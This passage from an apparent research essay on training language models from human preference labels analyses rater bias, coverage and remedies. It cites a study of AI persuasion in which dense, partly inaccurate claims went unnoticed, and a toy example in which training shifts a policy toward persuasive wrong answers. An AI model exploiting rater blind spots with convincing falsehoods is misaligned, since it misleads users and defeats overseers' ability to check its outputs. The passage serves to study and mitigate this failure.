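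Capacity also differs from bias. A rater who always picks the worse answer conveys as much information as one who always picks the better answer, because a learner who knew this could reverse the labels. But developers who took the labels at face value would train the worst policy available. Cao's bound covers even learners who know exactly how their raters err, so it can greatly understate the loss when developers don't know. The support for this premise comes from the decomposition and Xing's proof, and Cao's result adds little.

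### Do raters fall behind as models improve?

This premise has the weakest support. A direct test would have the same raters judge answers to the same tasks from increasingly capable models, and measure the raters' accuracy. There seems to be no published study like this. Asghari and colleagues assert that comparing answers becomes too hard for people as AI advances, but their experiment had no human raters.

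The nearest evidence concerns persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, reports experiments in which people discussed a policy question by text with either an AI system or a human persuader. In one experiment, the persuaders included 56 experts who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international debating competition. These experts chose the issues, researched them in advance and competed for cash prizes. They shifted people's agreement with a position by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a neutral conversation. The AI systems shifted it by 4.6 points more than the experts did.

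The advantage appears to come from the amount of text. AI replies averaged 294 words and arrived within a second, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI systems to human length and speed, the systems did no better than debaters who had trained against the AI. This limit also cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims explained 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect, and the number of accurate claims explained 75 per cent.

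People in the study mostly failed to notice inaccuracy. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with how strongly people felt their partner had lied or made things up. People also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. Raters face a similar problem with long answers. A rater with three minutes, as in Wen and colleagues' reading task, would have about five seconds for each of 37 claims.

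The comparison with rating has limits. The participants were forming opinions about policy, where there is often no correct answer, and the researchers did not pay them for accurate verdicts. The AI systems were instructed to persuade, and some of them made more accurate claims on average than the human persuaders. Among participants who answered a follow-up five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, but this doesn't lessen the concern for preference labels, which raters give immediately after reading. The study shows that fluent, dense text can exceed people's ability to check it, but not that raters' accuracy falls as models become more capable.

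A more capable model also makes fewer mistakes, so fewer wrong answers may get past raters even if they catch a smaller share of them, as in the calculation from Wen and colleagues' false positive rates and the accuracy gains in the critics' re-run. Raters also get better tools as models improve, including AI-written critiques.

How raters fail when a question is beyond them also matters. Some may judge by tone and length, which rewards persuasive errors. Others may choose at random. If raters can't tell a brilliant answer from an ordinary one and split their votes evenly, the two have the same label reward, and training doesn't change how often the model gives one relative to the other. The rater ceiling then stops rising, but training doesn't make the model worse. This counts as bias under the definition, since raters undervalue the brilliant answer and more labels won't correct that, but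 it is much less dangerous than a consistent preference for falsehoods.

### Does training find the errors?

The reweighting formula predicts that training moves probability towards overrated answers, and experiments such as those by Eisenstein and colleagues and by Kenton and colleagues found this shift. Because the formula contains only the score, errors from missing labels and from rater bias change the policy equally if they raise the score equally.

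Developers can respond by optimising less strongly. Ye and colleagues keep the KL penalty even in their online method, partly because labellers may be unrepresentative or make mistakes through lack of time, attention or care. But a strong penalty also limits how far the model can shift toward good answers.

In tests by Gao and colleagues, larger policies did not exploit a reward model's errors more than smaller ones did. When both were trained against the same kind of reward model, the gap between proxy and gold scores was very similar, and the gold score peaked at about the same distance from the starting model. The larger policies performed better overall but gained less from the optimisation. However, the judge was another model with fixed preferences, so the result does not show whether a more capable policy can write falsehoods that people find harder to catch, which is the danger the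 argument depends on.

### What each remedy achieves

The effect of a remedy depends on whether the labels cover the best answers and whether the raters are biased about them.

| Labels | More labels | Pessimism | Better raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cover the best answers, unbiased | Shrink the shortfall towards zero | Avoids answers that look good by chance | Reduce noise, so fewer labels are enough |
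| Cover the best answers, biased | Bring the policy to the rater ceiling, which may be below its starting point | Gives no protection unless developers widen it to allow for bias | Raise the ceiling |
| Miss the best answers, unbiased | Raise the data ceiling if they concern new kinds of answer | Keeps the policy at least as good as the reference, but misses better answers | Change little until they label new kinds of answer |
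| Miss the best answers, biased | Replace missing labels with biased ones | Keeps the policy near labelled answers, and accepts the bias there | Help fully only if they also label new kinds of answer |

Tasks with automatically checkable rewards, such as mathematics problems with known answers, have no rater bias. However, an incomplete check, like the two easy tests in Wen and colleagues' programming task, can have the same effect.

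When labels are biased and don't cover the best answers, pessimism can accidentally protect against the bias, as it usually did when raters had compared A and B only 10 times. Collecting more labels removes this protection.

### When new labels reach answers that raters judge badly

Online labelling extends coverage to the answers the improved model produces. Training has favoured answers that the same raters score highly, so these answers are not typical of what the raters usually judge. They may also be longer, more technical and harder to check. Developers can therefore raise the data ceiling while lowering the policy's true reward.

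In an invented example, each round of labelling lets the model attempt a more ambitious kind of answer. An honest answer in round k has a true reward of 0.5k and no rater bias. A persuasive wrong answer has a true reward of 0 and a rater bias of 0.2k² in its favour. After each round, the policy gives the answer with the highest label reward so far.

| Round | Label reward, honest | Label reward, wrong | Policy gives | True reward |
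|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | Honest answer | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.8 | Honest answer | 1.0 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.8 | Wrong answer | 0 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 3.2 | Wrong answer | 0 |

Coverage sets the limit for the first two rounds, and bias sets it from the third. A developer who stopped after round 2 would have a better model than one who continued, but could not tell this from the raters' scores, which rise in every round. If the bias grew by only 0.4 per round, the honest answer would win every time, true reward would reach 2.0 in round 4, and coverage would remain the limit throughout. Whether coverage or bias sets the limit therefore depends on whether rater bias grows faster than the real gains from more ambitious answers. No experiment has measured either rate with human raters.

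Efficient exploration can make the change harder to notice. Asghari and colleagues' algorithm requests labels where its networks' predictions differ. Once the networks all predict that the persuasive answer is better, the algorithm stops requesting labels for that answer, even though they all learned this error from the same rater. Bias can also reduce coverage. In Hahm and colleagues' experiment, most new pairs came to have the word "AI" in both answers.

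Developers can find out which limit they have reached by having two groups compare fresh answers from the latest policy and an earlier one. The usual raters judge the answers, and experts with the time and means to check them judge a small sample. If the usual raters prefer the earlier policy, the reward model has made errors that those raters can see, and labels on the new answers should help. If the usual raters prefer the latest policy but the experts prefer the earlier one, the raters are the limit, and more of their labels would strengthen the error. The comparison can't reveal the bias on questions that the experts can't judge either.
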